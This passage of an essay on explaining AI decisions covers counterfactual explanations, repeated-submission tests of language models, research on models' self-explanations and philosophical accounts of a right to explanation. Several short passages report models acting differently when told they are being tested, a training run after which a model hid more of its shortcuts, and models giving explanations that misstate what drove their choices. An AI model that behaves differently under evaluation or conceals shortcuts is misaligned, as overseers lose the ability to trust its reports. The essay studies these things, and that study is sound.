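Identifying the main reason for a decision is also difficult. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh mention several possible approaches, such as a causal analysis of the model or a search for factors that recur in many people's explanations, but they don't settle on one and accept that another type of explanation may suit the task better. Even for a simple rule, the two methods in the official interpretation of Regulation B can give different answers. The applicant with £40,000 was weakest on time in the job compared with people who had narrowly passed, but weakest on income compared with everyone who had applied. A lender that has to report the main reason can therefore still influence the answer by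 choosing the method, as it can by choosing among counterfactual explanations. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want developers to record their method and assumptions in advance and keep to them, even when the result is unwelcome.

They don't object to giving people practical advice. They propose that everyone receive an explanation aimed at understanding, and that advice on how to get a different result be called a "recommendation" when it doesn't give the main reason. This is sensible and need not make the letter much longer. The bank could tell the 65-year-old that age counted most against them and that lower debts and a higher income would have been enough. The law should concentrate on requiring the bank to give the main reason, which it has an obvious motive to leave out because the applicant could use it against the bank.

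### The tenant's position

The user whose assistant left a sentence out of a tenant's reference probably has none of these legal rights. The GDPR's right to an explanation applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and a missing sentence in a draft letter is unlikely to qualify. Drafting a letter also doesn't resemble the uses that the AI Act treats as high-risk. The developer can therefore choose whether to provide an explanation.

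In this case, the explanation about adding "as far as I know" serves both understanding and recourse. CK needed a court to find out whether the company's account was true, but the user can test the explanation by adding the words, submitting the request again and seeing what the assistant writes.

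## Testing what would have changed a language model's answer

A bank's formula gives the same application the same score every time, but a language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same request can get different replies. Adding "as far as I know" to the request for a tenant reference and resubmitting it once therefore proves little, because the sentence about rent might have appeared even if the user had resubmitted the request unchanged.

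*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each. The runs differed in their random draws and in temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words. Another model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) describes a simulated trading job in which DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5% of runs at temperature zero and in 53% at 0.6. Chatbot users usually can't see the temperature setting.

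### What to change and what to count

The search methods for loans need a list of facts and a distance function, which free text doesn't have. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* by giving language models tables turned into sentences. In one task, a model judged from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The task had only 1,920 possible cases, so the researchers could ask the model about all of them and map its decision boundary. The same can't be done for requests for a reference, because nobody can list every possible request.

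Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, point out that no single distance captures how similar two texts are, and they measured changes in both wording and meaning. The two measures can rank changes differently. Adding "I was the landlord" to the tenant request takes four words, one fewer than adding "as far as I know", but it changes the meaning more. A test on free text can therefore show that a change alters the reply, but not that it is the smallest change that would.

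The reply is also a whole letter, so the tester has to decide which feature of it counts as the decision. A letter that says the tenant "always paid on time" clearly contains the sentence, but one that says "I understand that rent was never a problem" could count either way. The tester should decide how to count such cases before reading any letters. Otherwise, they could choose whichever reading gives the most convenient result.

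A simple outcome is easier to count reliably. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Two people sorted the models' free-form replies into five verdicts and agreed on 66% of them. They agreed on 89% when they only judged whether the reply blamed the poster. The result also depends on the grader. In Larsen's study, one model had inconsistent labels on 32% of requests when Llama 70B did the grading and 27% when Claude 3.5 Haiku did.

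### The repeated-submission test

For the tenant reference, the test could go as follows:

1. Name the outcome. Here it is that the letter states, without qualification, that the tenant always paid rent on time.
2. Write a second version of the request that changes one fact which might matter morally, such as whether the user was the landlord, and keep every other word the same.
3. Write control versions that change something which should make no difference, such as the tenant's name. The new name shouldn't suggest a different sex or ethnicity, since swapping social groups is a test of its own.
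4. Submit each version many times, always in a new conversation. Otherwise the model's earlier answer could influence the next one.
5. Count how often the outcome occurs with each version and compare the rates.

Suppose the test gives these results, which are invented:

| Version of the request | Letters with the sentence, out of 100 | Difference from the original |
|---|---|---|
| As asked | 8 | |
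| The user says they were the landlord | 91 | +83 points (± 8) |
| The tenant has another name | 9 | +1 point (± 8) |

The margin of error for the difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, with n runs of each version, is

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

For the landlord version, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.000736 + 0.000819) = 0.077, or about 8 percentage points. With 95% confidence, being the landlord raises the rate by 75 to 91 points. For the name, the range is −7 to +9 points, so there is no sign that the name matters, but a small effect is still possible.

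Small effects take many more runs to detect. If a fact raised the rate from 15% to 25%, the margin of error with 100 runs of each version would be 11 points, too wide to tell the 10-point effect from chance. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

The assistant's explanation also mentioned keeping the payment records. In the invented results, being the landlord was nearly always enough, so the explanation was longer than necessary. To find out whether the records alone would also be enough, the tester would need another version in which the user has the records but isn't the landlord.

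### Why the explanation has to be about probabilities

"I would have included the sentence if you had been the landlord" is slightly too strong, because nine of the 100 letters for landlords left the sentence out and eight of the original letters included it. An accurate explanation would be that saying you are the landlord raises the chance of getting the sentence from about 8% to about 91%.

The user, however, wants to know about the one letter they received, which lacked the sentence. If both versions were run with the same 100 sets of random draws, 92 letters would lack the sentence with the request as asked, and 91 would have it with the landlord version. At most eight of those 91 would have had it before, so at least 83 of the 92, or 90%, must have gained it. Leaving aside the margin of error, the simple explanation would be right for at least nine in ten users whose letters lacked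 the sentence.

If the landlord version had produced the sentence in only 40 of 100 letters, the same reasoning gives between 32 and 40 of the 92, or 35% to 43%. Being the landlord would still make the sentence five times as likely, but telling a user that they would have got the sentence would be false more often than not. The validity of an explanation is therefore a matter of degree for a language model, whereas an explanation of a bank's formula is either valid or not. Readers can't tell how strong an explanation of a language model's answer is unless it includes the rates.

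### Earlier work on context that reverses a judgment

Before chatbots became popular, researchers were looking for facts that change a program's moral judgments. In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) worked with Delphi, a model that judged short descriptions of actions. They trained a second model to ask the question whose answer would most affect Delphi's judgment. Offering someone a cup of coffee is generally fine, but offering it to a toddler is not, so "Who did you offer it to?" is a better question than "When did you offer it?"

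For each question, their software made up one answer that would make the action more acceptable and one that would make it less acceptable. It added each answer to the description and had Delphi estimate the probabilities that the action was bad, acceptable or good. The further apart the two sets of probabilities were, the greater the reward for the question. This search for a difference-maker needs no distance function, because it looks for the largest effect on the judgment instead of the smallest change to the case.

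In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) generated contexts that make an action more or less acceptable, with a reason for each. For example, setting a fire is more acceptable at a barbecue, and less acceptable in a field of dry grass because the fire is likely to get out of control. Their collection covers 115,000 actions and 578,000 contexts, and human raters accepted 86% of the contexts in a sample. It shows which facts people think should change a judgment, but not whether those facts change what a particular model does, which later researchers have tested directly.

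### Changing one fact at a time

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They changed one aspect of each dilemma. One change stated the good consequences of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family or friends. Each model answered every version 60 times in separate sessions, with different question formats and the options in both orders.

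Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the consequences had the largest effect on the models on average, but the smallest in a survey of 132 people, at 8 points, compared with 12 for personal relationships. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the changes as they did. A developer that checks only whether its model gives acceptable answers could therefore miss that the model gives weight to different facts than people do.

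Libert and colleagues tested nine models on three scenarios, raising the stakes of each in steps. In one, a model works in technical support and can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined one because of the cost. The price rises in five steps, from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. They ran each version 100 times on the nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest, which suggests a learned norm against selling people things they can't afford. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large hardly responded to the price. GPT-5.4 recommended the upgrade less often with each increase up to the fourth price, then more often at the fifth, a pattern that is hard to explain by a norm.

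Sometimes changing a fact that ought to matter barely changes a model's answer. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that people gave an average approval rating of 2.56 to someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. The rating fell to −0.32 when the person instead pays off debts before buying food for their children. GPT-4o-mini rated the two almost the same, at 3.7 and 3.81. One would expect this result if the model responded to a sentence's wording rather than its meaning.

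Changing whether a model refuses can be just as hard. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) varied what a model was told about its user, for example that the user was an assistant for a children's after-school homework programme. This hardly ever turned an answer into a refusal. A test like this may try only facts that make no difference, and the user then has no counterfactual explanation.

### How often irrelevant wording changes the verdict

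Controls matter because language models respond to many things that shouldn't affect a moral judgment. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum, altered them in 11 ways and collected about 129,000 verdicts from four models, all since replaced by newer ones. Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is no more than chance would explain, because repeated runs on the same unaltered post gave different verdicts 8.3% of the time.

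Retelling the same events from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts. Moving the instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5%, and letting models answer freely instead of choosing a verdict changed 55%, though some of that is because free replies are hard to sort. The unstable verdicts were mostly in cases where the models had found nobody or everybody at fault.

Libert and colleagues found much larger effects in scenarios they designed so that either choice was defensible. They worded each scenario five ways, keeping the facts and figures the same. At one level of stakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates for two of these versions differed by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had at least one gap of more than 50 points. These are worst cases, but a tester who tries only one wording can't know whether they have hit one.

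The margin of error calculated earlier allows only for chance, not for differences between wordings. To isolate the effect of wording, Libert and colleagues subtract the variance that chance alone would produce, p(1 − p)/n, from the variance between wordings. Suppose, again with invented figures, that five wordings of the original tenant request produced the sentence in 8, 9, 35, 12 and 6 letters out of 100. The average is 14 and the variance is 142.5. Chance accounts for about 12 of that, leaving 130.5 due to wording, or a standard deviation of about 11 points. The landlord's 83 points would still stand out clearly, but the shifts of 5 to 15 points that Sauter and Schirmer found would not if they came from a single wording. Averaging over several question formats and many dilemmas, as they did, makes such shifts more credible.

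Even text unrelated to a question can affect a language model's answer. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short stories, such as one about a foul smell, before moral questions. Unpleasant stories lowered a small Llama model's probability of choosing the clearly right action by more than 30 percentage points on average. GPT-4.1's answers changed much less, and on two of the three sets of questions the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

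Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They asked eight recent models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, with and without distracting material. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed but not what the lists were about. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the lists for the same case scored 0.80 to 0.86 on average, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for unrelated cases. This is compatible with the other results, because two people can list the same considerations and still decide differently. It suggests that models' answers are unstable more because of how the models weigh considerations than because of which ones they identify.

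### Where the test breaks down

An edit that seems to change one fact may change several. Changing a prompt to say that the user is the landlord makes them someone who knows more about the payments, and also the person who will sign the letter and take responsibility for it. Either difference may explain a change in the assistant's answer.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had the same problem when they added remarks such as "everyone I talked to says I did the right thing". Such a remark is both weak evidence about the quarrel and an attempt to persuade, and the test can't separate the two. In one case, a man whose girlfriend got anxious from caffeine asked whether he was wrong to question her choice to drink tea. In a version where he wrote "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. The events were the same,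 but he perhaps seems less considerate in the second version.

Edited cases can also be unnatural. A request in which the landlord asks how to contact the landlord would confuse a human reader too, so the reply would show little about the norm. Sauter and Schirmer started with 680 dilemmas and kept 302 after excluding those where the change was impossible or sounded wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people check 100 edited posts, and 94% passed every check. People have to make these checks, and deciding that an edit is morally irrelevant requires a moral judgment.

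A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test transcript as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. They were answering a direct question, so this doesn't show that they notice tests unprompted or change their behaviour when they do. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model because the model remarked so often that it was being tested.

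Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, measured whether telling models they are being tested changes their answers. Twenty current models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Five facts, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, could each be low or high, which gives 32 combinations. Each model rated every combination ten times, then repeated the ratings with "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start of the prompt.

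The added sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3. The chance of success had the largest effect in 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect in 12 when it was added, mainly because the chance of success counted for less. Comparing two versions under the same test conditions therefore doesn't solve the problem, since the test can change the difference it is meant to measure. The tenant test is less exposed to this problem than most tests, because each copy looks like an ordinary request and the model can't see the other copies.

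The remaining difficulty is the number of runs required. The tenant test needs 300 letters, and Libert and colleagues used 10,500 runs per model for three scenarios. A developer can do this easily, but a user would have to open a new conversation for each letter, and the company might update the model in the meantime. Fewer runs are enough when the effect is very large. If the sentence appeared in one of ten letters written from the original request and nine of ten written for a landlord, the margin of error would be roughly 26 percentage points, and the difference of 80 would still be clear. But few people would generate 20 letters over one missing sentence, and most will ask the assistant why it left the sentence out.

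## Whether a model can say what would have changed its answer

When a user asks an assistant why it left a sentence out of a letter, the assistant may name a change to the request that would have made it include the sentence, usually without having tried that change. This is a self-generated counterfactual. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) note that an advantage of such explanations is that they avoid the heavy computation used to search for a counterfactual from outside the model. Mayne and colleagues (2025) cite this work as evidence that the changes models name typically alter their answers. But a change that alters the answer can still be much larger than necessary, and the earlier research had not measured this.

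### Any change, or the smallest one

Mayne and colleagues used tables small enough that they could ask a model about every possible case. Besides the income task described earlier, they had models judge whether a house was worth more than $1.5 million, based on its floor area and the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 cases). They also had models judge whether a person had heart disease, based on age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 cases). They tested seven models, all of which newer ones have since replaced: o3, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Llama 3.3, Gemma 2 and two versions of DeepSeek-R1.

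For each case, the model gave its answer and then altered the case so that it would have given the opposite one. The researchers submitted the altered case in a new conversation, and counted the explanation as valid if the answer changed. Because they already knew the model's answer to every case, they could also find the nearest case that would have changed it. They measured how far the model had overshot:

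excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

Here x is the original case, x′ is the model's altered case and x* is the nearest case with the opposite answer. The distance d is the average change across the facts, with each change measured as a share of that fact's full range, so d runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model predicts that a house with 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors is worth less than $1.5 million, and that 5,000 square feet would have been enough to change its answer. Floor area in the data runs from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so this change covers 21% of the range. Averaged over the four facts about the house, that is a distance of 0.05. If the model instead gives the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is 0.64 and the excess is 0.59. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one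 worth more than $1.5 million, it gave the largest possible house 46% of the time.

When the researchers asked for a counterfactual without further conditions, o3 always gave a valid one on all three tasks. But its counterfactuals overshot by an average of 16% of the full span of the data for income, 42% for house prices and 50% for heart disease. Across all models and tasks, only about 3% of explanations gave the smallest change that would have worked.

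The researchers then asked the models for the smallest change and told them how they would measure it. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36% because many of their changes were now too small to alter their answers. Only around 40% of o3's explanations worked, but those overshot the minimum by just 1% or 2%. The average share of explanations that found the exact minimum rose to 15%, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

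An explanation that overshoots is true but gives the recipient little information. A homeowner who hears about the largest possible house can't tell that 2,000 more square feet would have been enough, or that the number of bathrooms made no difference. They may also give up on a change they could have made. An explanation that undershoots is false, and it can do more harm because it sounds precise. Suppose a model rates a patient with a blood pressure of 135 as high-risk and reports that 130 would have meant low risk, when the rating would only have changed at 115. The doctor will think the patient is a borderline case, and may expect a low-risk rating if treatment brings the reading down to 130.

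### Why the models miss

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these errors. The main problem was not that the models' answers were too unstable for any explanation to be reliable. They gave Llama 3.3 the income task in 50 different wordings, and 91% of the explanations that had failed originally failed under all 50. Arithmetic was not the main problem either, at least for the reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Given a house and four alternatives, these models picked the nearest alternative at least 98% of the time.

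The models seemed to have more trouble predicting their own answers. The researchers read 30 samples of one DeepSeek model's reasoning on the house task. The model compared distances correctly but never explicitly addressed how it would itself judge the altered house, and it often wrote as if another model had made the judgment. Instructing it to predict its own answer at each step raised validity only from 21% to 23%. The researchers suggest that this is unsurprising because ordinary training rewards knowledge of the world and problem solving, but never predicting what the model would answer in another conversation.

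### Whether larger models do better

The generally more capable of these seven models were not clearly better at explaining their own answers. Kalyvas and colleagues found the opposite with ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which were already old when the study appeared in 2026. The models judged whether a film review was positive or whether one sentence followed from another. Each model then edited the text as little as possible to reverse its judgment, and judged the edited version from scratch.

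Larger models reversed their own judgments far more often. On film reviews, the rate rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen. Each doubling of model size was associated with an increase of about 12 percentage points.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In a film review, replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes the judgment a lot, so a model can succeed without locating its decision boundary. Finding the smallest change in someone's age that would alter a prediction requires locating that boundary almost exactly. Kalyvas and colleagues also included much smaller models, starting at about 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), whereas the smallest model in the 2025 study had 27 billion. Most of the improvement came at the lower end of the size range. The Qwen model with 72 billion parameters did no better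 than the one with 32 billion on either task when results were averaged over the ways of asking.

The studies also measure minimal change differently. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text the model kept, not whether a smaller edit would have worked. A model that changes three words in a long review scores well even if changing one would have been enough. The high success rates in Kalyvas and colleagues' study are therefore compatible with the overshooting that Mayne and colleagues found.

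Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking the model to list the words responsible for its judgment and then change only those. This usually kept more of the original text and put more of the edits on words that people had marked as evidence. But with the largest Qwen model, it changed the judgment for 83% of film reviews, compared with 94% for a plain request. The model's explanations looked more like a person's but described its behaviour less accurately. This didn't happen with every model. The word-listing method beat the plain request slightly more often than not, though it did worse than keeping the original judgment in the conversation in 13 of 20 comparisons. A developer who judged explanations by how sensible they looked could still choose the less accurate method.

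### Predicting a model from its reasons

A model may also give a reason without naming a specific change that would have altered its answer. If it gives a patient's age as the deciding factor, a reader should be able to predict a different answer for a younger patient. Researchers can therefore test an explanation by checking whether it helps someone predict the model's answers to similar cases.

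Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases about health, business and ethics. Five models, four of them also among the 18, acted as readers. Each saw a model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, first without the explanation and then with it. If A₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and A₁ the share with it, the score is

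(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised readers' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, which removed about 35% of their errors. Across the 18 models, the share of errors removed ranged from 11% to 37%. Newer versions have since replaced even the study's most advanced models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

These results are more encouraging than the earlier ones, but not all of the benefit came from information a model had about itself. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the readers still got about nine-tenths of the benefit. The model's own explanation removed only another 2% to 4% of the errors. Explanations also corrected the readers' tendency to expect a different answer whenever the case changed. The two strongest readers had less of this tendency and gained only about 5 percentage points.

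Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations also helped people predict a model's answers, though how much they helped depended on how the researchers had altered the questions and who was predicting. Participants also became more confident, which is a risk when an explanation is wrong. In the study of 18 models, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction.

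Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas, where they removed only 6% of prediction errors, compared with 43% on a diabetes task. Explanations by some of the smaller models made predictions on the dilemmas worse. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

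Anyone who accepted the stated principle would have expected the car to continue straight ahead both times. An accurate counterfactual explanation would have shown that the choice depended on the victims' sex, which is what a critic would want to know. That explanation would also have been harder to defend. The models may not have been hiding a bias, however. In the income and cancer tasks, Mayne and colleagues found that sensitive facts such as race and sex were not the ones that made explanations most misleading. They think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the relevant facts.

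None of the explanations included how uncertain the model's answer was, although a perfectly accurate explanation would. An assistant that would include a particular sentence in 40% of letters may therefore explain leaving it out as confidently as one that would never include it.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. With the Qwen 3 models, readers learned less from this reasoning than from the much shorter explanations meant for users. Training can also change what a model writes in its reasoning without improving what it does. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small experimental run that penalised what a model wrote in its reasoning. The penalty cut the model's use of words about taking shortcuts by 61%. The model did not take fewer shortcuts, as far as Google could tell,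 and the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11% to 36%.

### Training on checked counterfactuals

If ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its own answers, a developer could add training that does. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that nobody has perfectly accurate explanations to train on. But researchers can alter a prompt, see whether the answer changes, and train the model on the result.

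*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated this process. The software looked for odd behaviour in a model's replies to real users' prompts, then edited each prompt in several ways and counted how often the behaviour recurred. For example, Gemma 3 misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 replies. After the software renamed two quantities in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. Each full investigation cost one or two dollars.

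The researchers turned such results into about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour, and trained models to answer them. They then tested the models on a task the training had not targeted. A user described a quarrel from Reddit and added an opinion, such as being sure that the poster was not in the wrong. The model's verdict agreed with the user's opinion in every test case, but in half of them it would have been the same without the opinion. The model had to predict whether removing the opinion would change its verdict.

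Before training, the small Qwen3-8B always said yes when asked whether the user had swayed it, so it was right half the time. After training, it was right about 87% of the time. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B always said no before training and improved only to about 56%. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations from outside, was right about 78% of the time for the small model and 65% for the large one. Because each untrained model gave the same answer every time, its answers in this test carried no information about whether the user had swayed it.

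The improvement may not come from self-knowledge. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a different model on the same facts about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B did. The study of 18 models, however, found a small advantage for a model's own explanations, so the question remains open. An accurate prediction is equally useful to a user whether it comes from self-knowledge or from learned facts about the model's behaviour.

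The training worked less well for open questions, though, which are what users usually ask. The researchers also trained models to write full explanations, then asked them why they had reached their verdicts on the Reddit quarrels. The small model's explanations cited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where it had affected the verdict, but also in 82% of those where it had not. The large model did better, at 61% and 31%. On other kinds of behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak readers predict the model but misled strong ones, because the explanations named specific changes with confidence and were often wrong.

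Training can also change a model's behaviour, so explanations that were accurate at the start may become inaccurate. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on facts about its original behaviour while discouraging that behaviour from changing. The behaviour still changed somewhat, but the model's explanations mostly changed to match. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model gave the one that fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time on multiple-choice questions with a hint, 82% on moral verdicts and 63% on refusals. When training did not discourage changes in behaviour, the explanations fitted the old model better than the new one. Each model learned to explain the effect of only one kind of cue, so these results don't show that it could explain an unfamiliar decision.

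### Treating the explanation as a hypothesis

Most of these experiments ask for one of two or a few possible answers, such as high or low risk. That makes an explanation easy to check, but an assistant that drafts a letter or declines part of a request has many more options. The tests involving Reddit verdicts and the self-driving car are closer to moral conduct, but they also reduce it to a choice between labels. It is reasonable to infer that models also have trouble explaining open-ended conduct, but these experiments did not test that. The models tested are no longer the best available, so the exact error rates may not apply to current assistants.

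A user can still ask the model for an explanation to find a change to try, then submit the changed input several times to see whether it works. As *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes, explanations vary between runs as answers do, so asking again may produce a different suggestion.

The assistant's explanation in the tenant example was valid but too large because it included unnecessary payment records. Most explanations that models gave when nobody asked for the smallest change were also valid but too large. A user who has confirmed that the full change works can therefore remove one part at a time and try again. If the full change fails, the explanation was wrong and the user can ask for another.

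Few users will run this test themselves, but a developer could have the assistant do it. Before telling the user what would have changed its answer, the assistant could run the altered request several times and drop any explanation that failed. Its explanation would then be based on a test of the system, as a bank's explanation can be.

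## Whether a fact that changes the outcome is a reason for it

Suppose the assistant tests its explanation before replying and finds that it holds, because the letter nearly always states that the tenant paid rent on time when the user is the landlord. The user now knows what would have changed the letter but may still wonder why being the landlord should matter. The fact that the user wasn't the landlord is a difference-maker, a fact without which the decision would have been different. A user who wonders why it should matter is asking for a justifying reason, something that counts in favour of the decision and so helps to show that it was right.

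A fact that changes a decision can also be a reason for it. If a bank refuses a loan because the applicant's income wouldn't cover the repayments, the low income changes the outcome and supports the refusal. But a fact can change a decision without being a reason for it, as when the person in the 2017 article trusted someone for being a Capricorn.

### Why the fact made a difference

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that to judge whether a decision was fair, people often need to know why a particular fact made a difference to it. She starts from the purposes of explanations, which include judging fairness, pursuing one's own goals, and finding out whether a system harms society. A good explanation has to suit the person asking. An engineer who asks about a stolen car may want to know how the glass broke, while a friend of the thief wants to know why the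 thief took it.

Taylor accepts that one can at least partly explain an event by identifying a difference-maker, and often that is enough. An applicant who hears that a short loan history led to a refusal knows what to work on. But this doesn't show whether the lender is fair, because the difference-maker is the same whether the lender values a long loan history as a sign of responsible credit use or only because people with long histories tend to be well off. In the latter case, the practice is arguably less fair and could entrench existing inequality.

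Her other example is a conspiracy video that YouTube recommends because it resembles videos the viewer has already watched. This seems fairly harmless if people simply like similar videos, but more exploitative if the system favours such videos because people who watch them are especially likely to binge.

In cases like these, Taylor thinks people need a reason explanation, which gives the decision-maker's own motivation. Someone might explain a donation by saying that they thought it was the right thing to do. Taylor doubts that such an explanation makes sense for an automated system. Anyone who asks for one ends up looking for the reason in the engineer, the company or society at large. With loans there may be a person to ask, since someone at the bank chose to include loan history. But when the norm is learned, probably nobody at the developer decided that a landlord's word should count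 for more.

However, Taylor writes that people want both the justification and the motivation for a fact's making a difference. A system without motives can't report any, but a justification doesn't depend on motives. For example, a landlord's word about the rent is better evidence than a stranger's because the landlord saw the payments arrive, and this is true whatever went on inside the assistant. The developer or the assistant can offer that justification, and the user can judge whether it is any good, but it remains uncertain whether the assistant's behaviour follows it.

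### Judging systems by their outcomes

Taylor sees two further obstacles to a right to explanation. Difference-makers may be hard to find in complex systems, though less so when someone can rerun the system on altered cases. A right to explanation would also require far more openness than anyone ever expected of bank managers or actuaries.

She therefore suggests judging automated systems by their outcomes instead of their reasons. In her view, asking such a system to account for its reasons is like asking a cloud why it rained on you. If a system consistently favours the rich or promotes racist judicial policies, that alone is grounds to object to it. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists think.

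Taylor admits that it is unclear how well outcomes can serve all the purposes of explanations. Outcomes are good evidence of how a bank treats a group overall, but an applicant can't tell from refusal rates whether the bank made a mistake in their case. For tenant references, a developer could count how often the letters mislead the next landlord and how often honest tenants lose a flat over a missing sentence. Those figures would help the developer decide whether to keep the norm, but they wouldn't give the user an answer about their own letter.

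### What people need to argue their own case

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that institutions owe people explanations. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a complex, proprietary model to identify poorly performing teachers, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it couldn't explain. Vredenburgh compares the teachers to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the charge against him or the rules of the court.

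They all lack what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to have a say in the rules, plan one's life around them, and get mistakes and unfairness corrected. She thinks people need these abilities in hierarchical institutions they can't realistically avoid, and that such institutions are neither legitimate nor fair if people lack them.

Vredenburgh distinguishes the decision-maker's motives from the causes of a decision and from the reasons that count in its favour. People usually don't need to know the motives. To comment on a rule or contest its use, they need a rule-based normative explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, they need a rule-based causal explanation, which combines the rule with general facts about what leads to the outcomes it rewards, such as repaying a loan. She contrasts this with the 2017 proposal, which links a model's inputs to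 its outputs.

One of her examples shows what a counterfactual explanation can miss. To detect welfare debts, the Australian government used an algorithm that assumed people earned their income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 from six months of seasonal work and claimed benefits for the other six. The algorithm would assume an income of about A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which the person earned nothing, and might issue a debt notice. It could be true that a yearly income of A$15,000 would have prevented the notice, but that explanation would hide the algorithm's mistake. After public campaigns revealed the method, people could correct their notices without knowing the details of their own case.

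Vredenburgh also argues that evidence of unfairness is no substitute for reasons. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, all involving personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family and wouldn't have known what to make of the score. Similarly, someone who loses a job offer because of her credit score probably won't know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it may be a poor one, so she needs to be told the supposed reason before she can challenge it.

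Vredenburgh suggests in a footnote that this account could extend to social norms and practices that produce stable patterns of behaviour, since there are reasons for and against these too. It might then cover learned norms, which otherwise seem to fall outside it because nobody has written them down as rules. For complex algorithms, she would accept a simplified description of the rules, with free expert help in using it. The right doesn't apply when little is at stake, so it probably wouldn't cover a sentence missing from a draft letter.

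### Whether there is a general right

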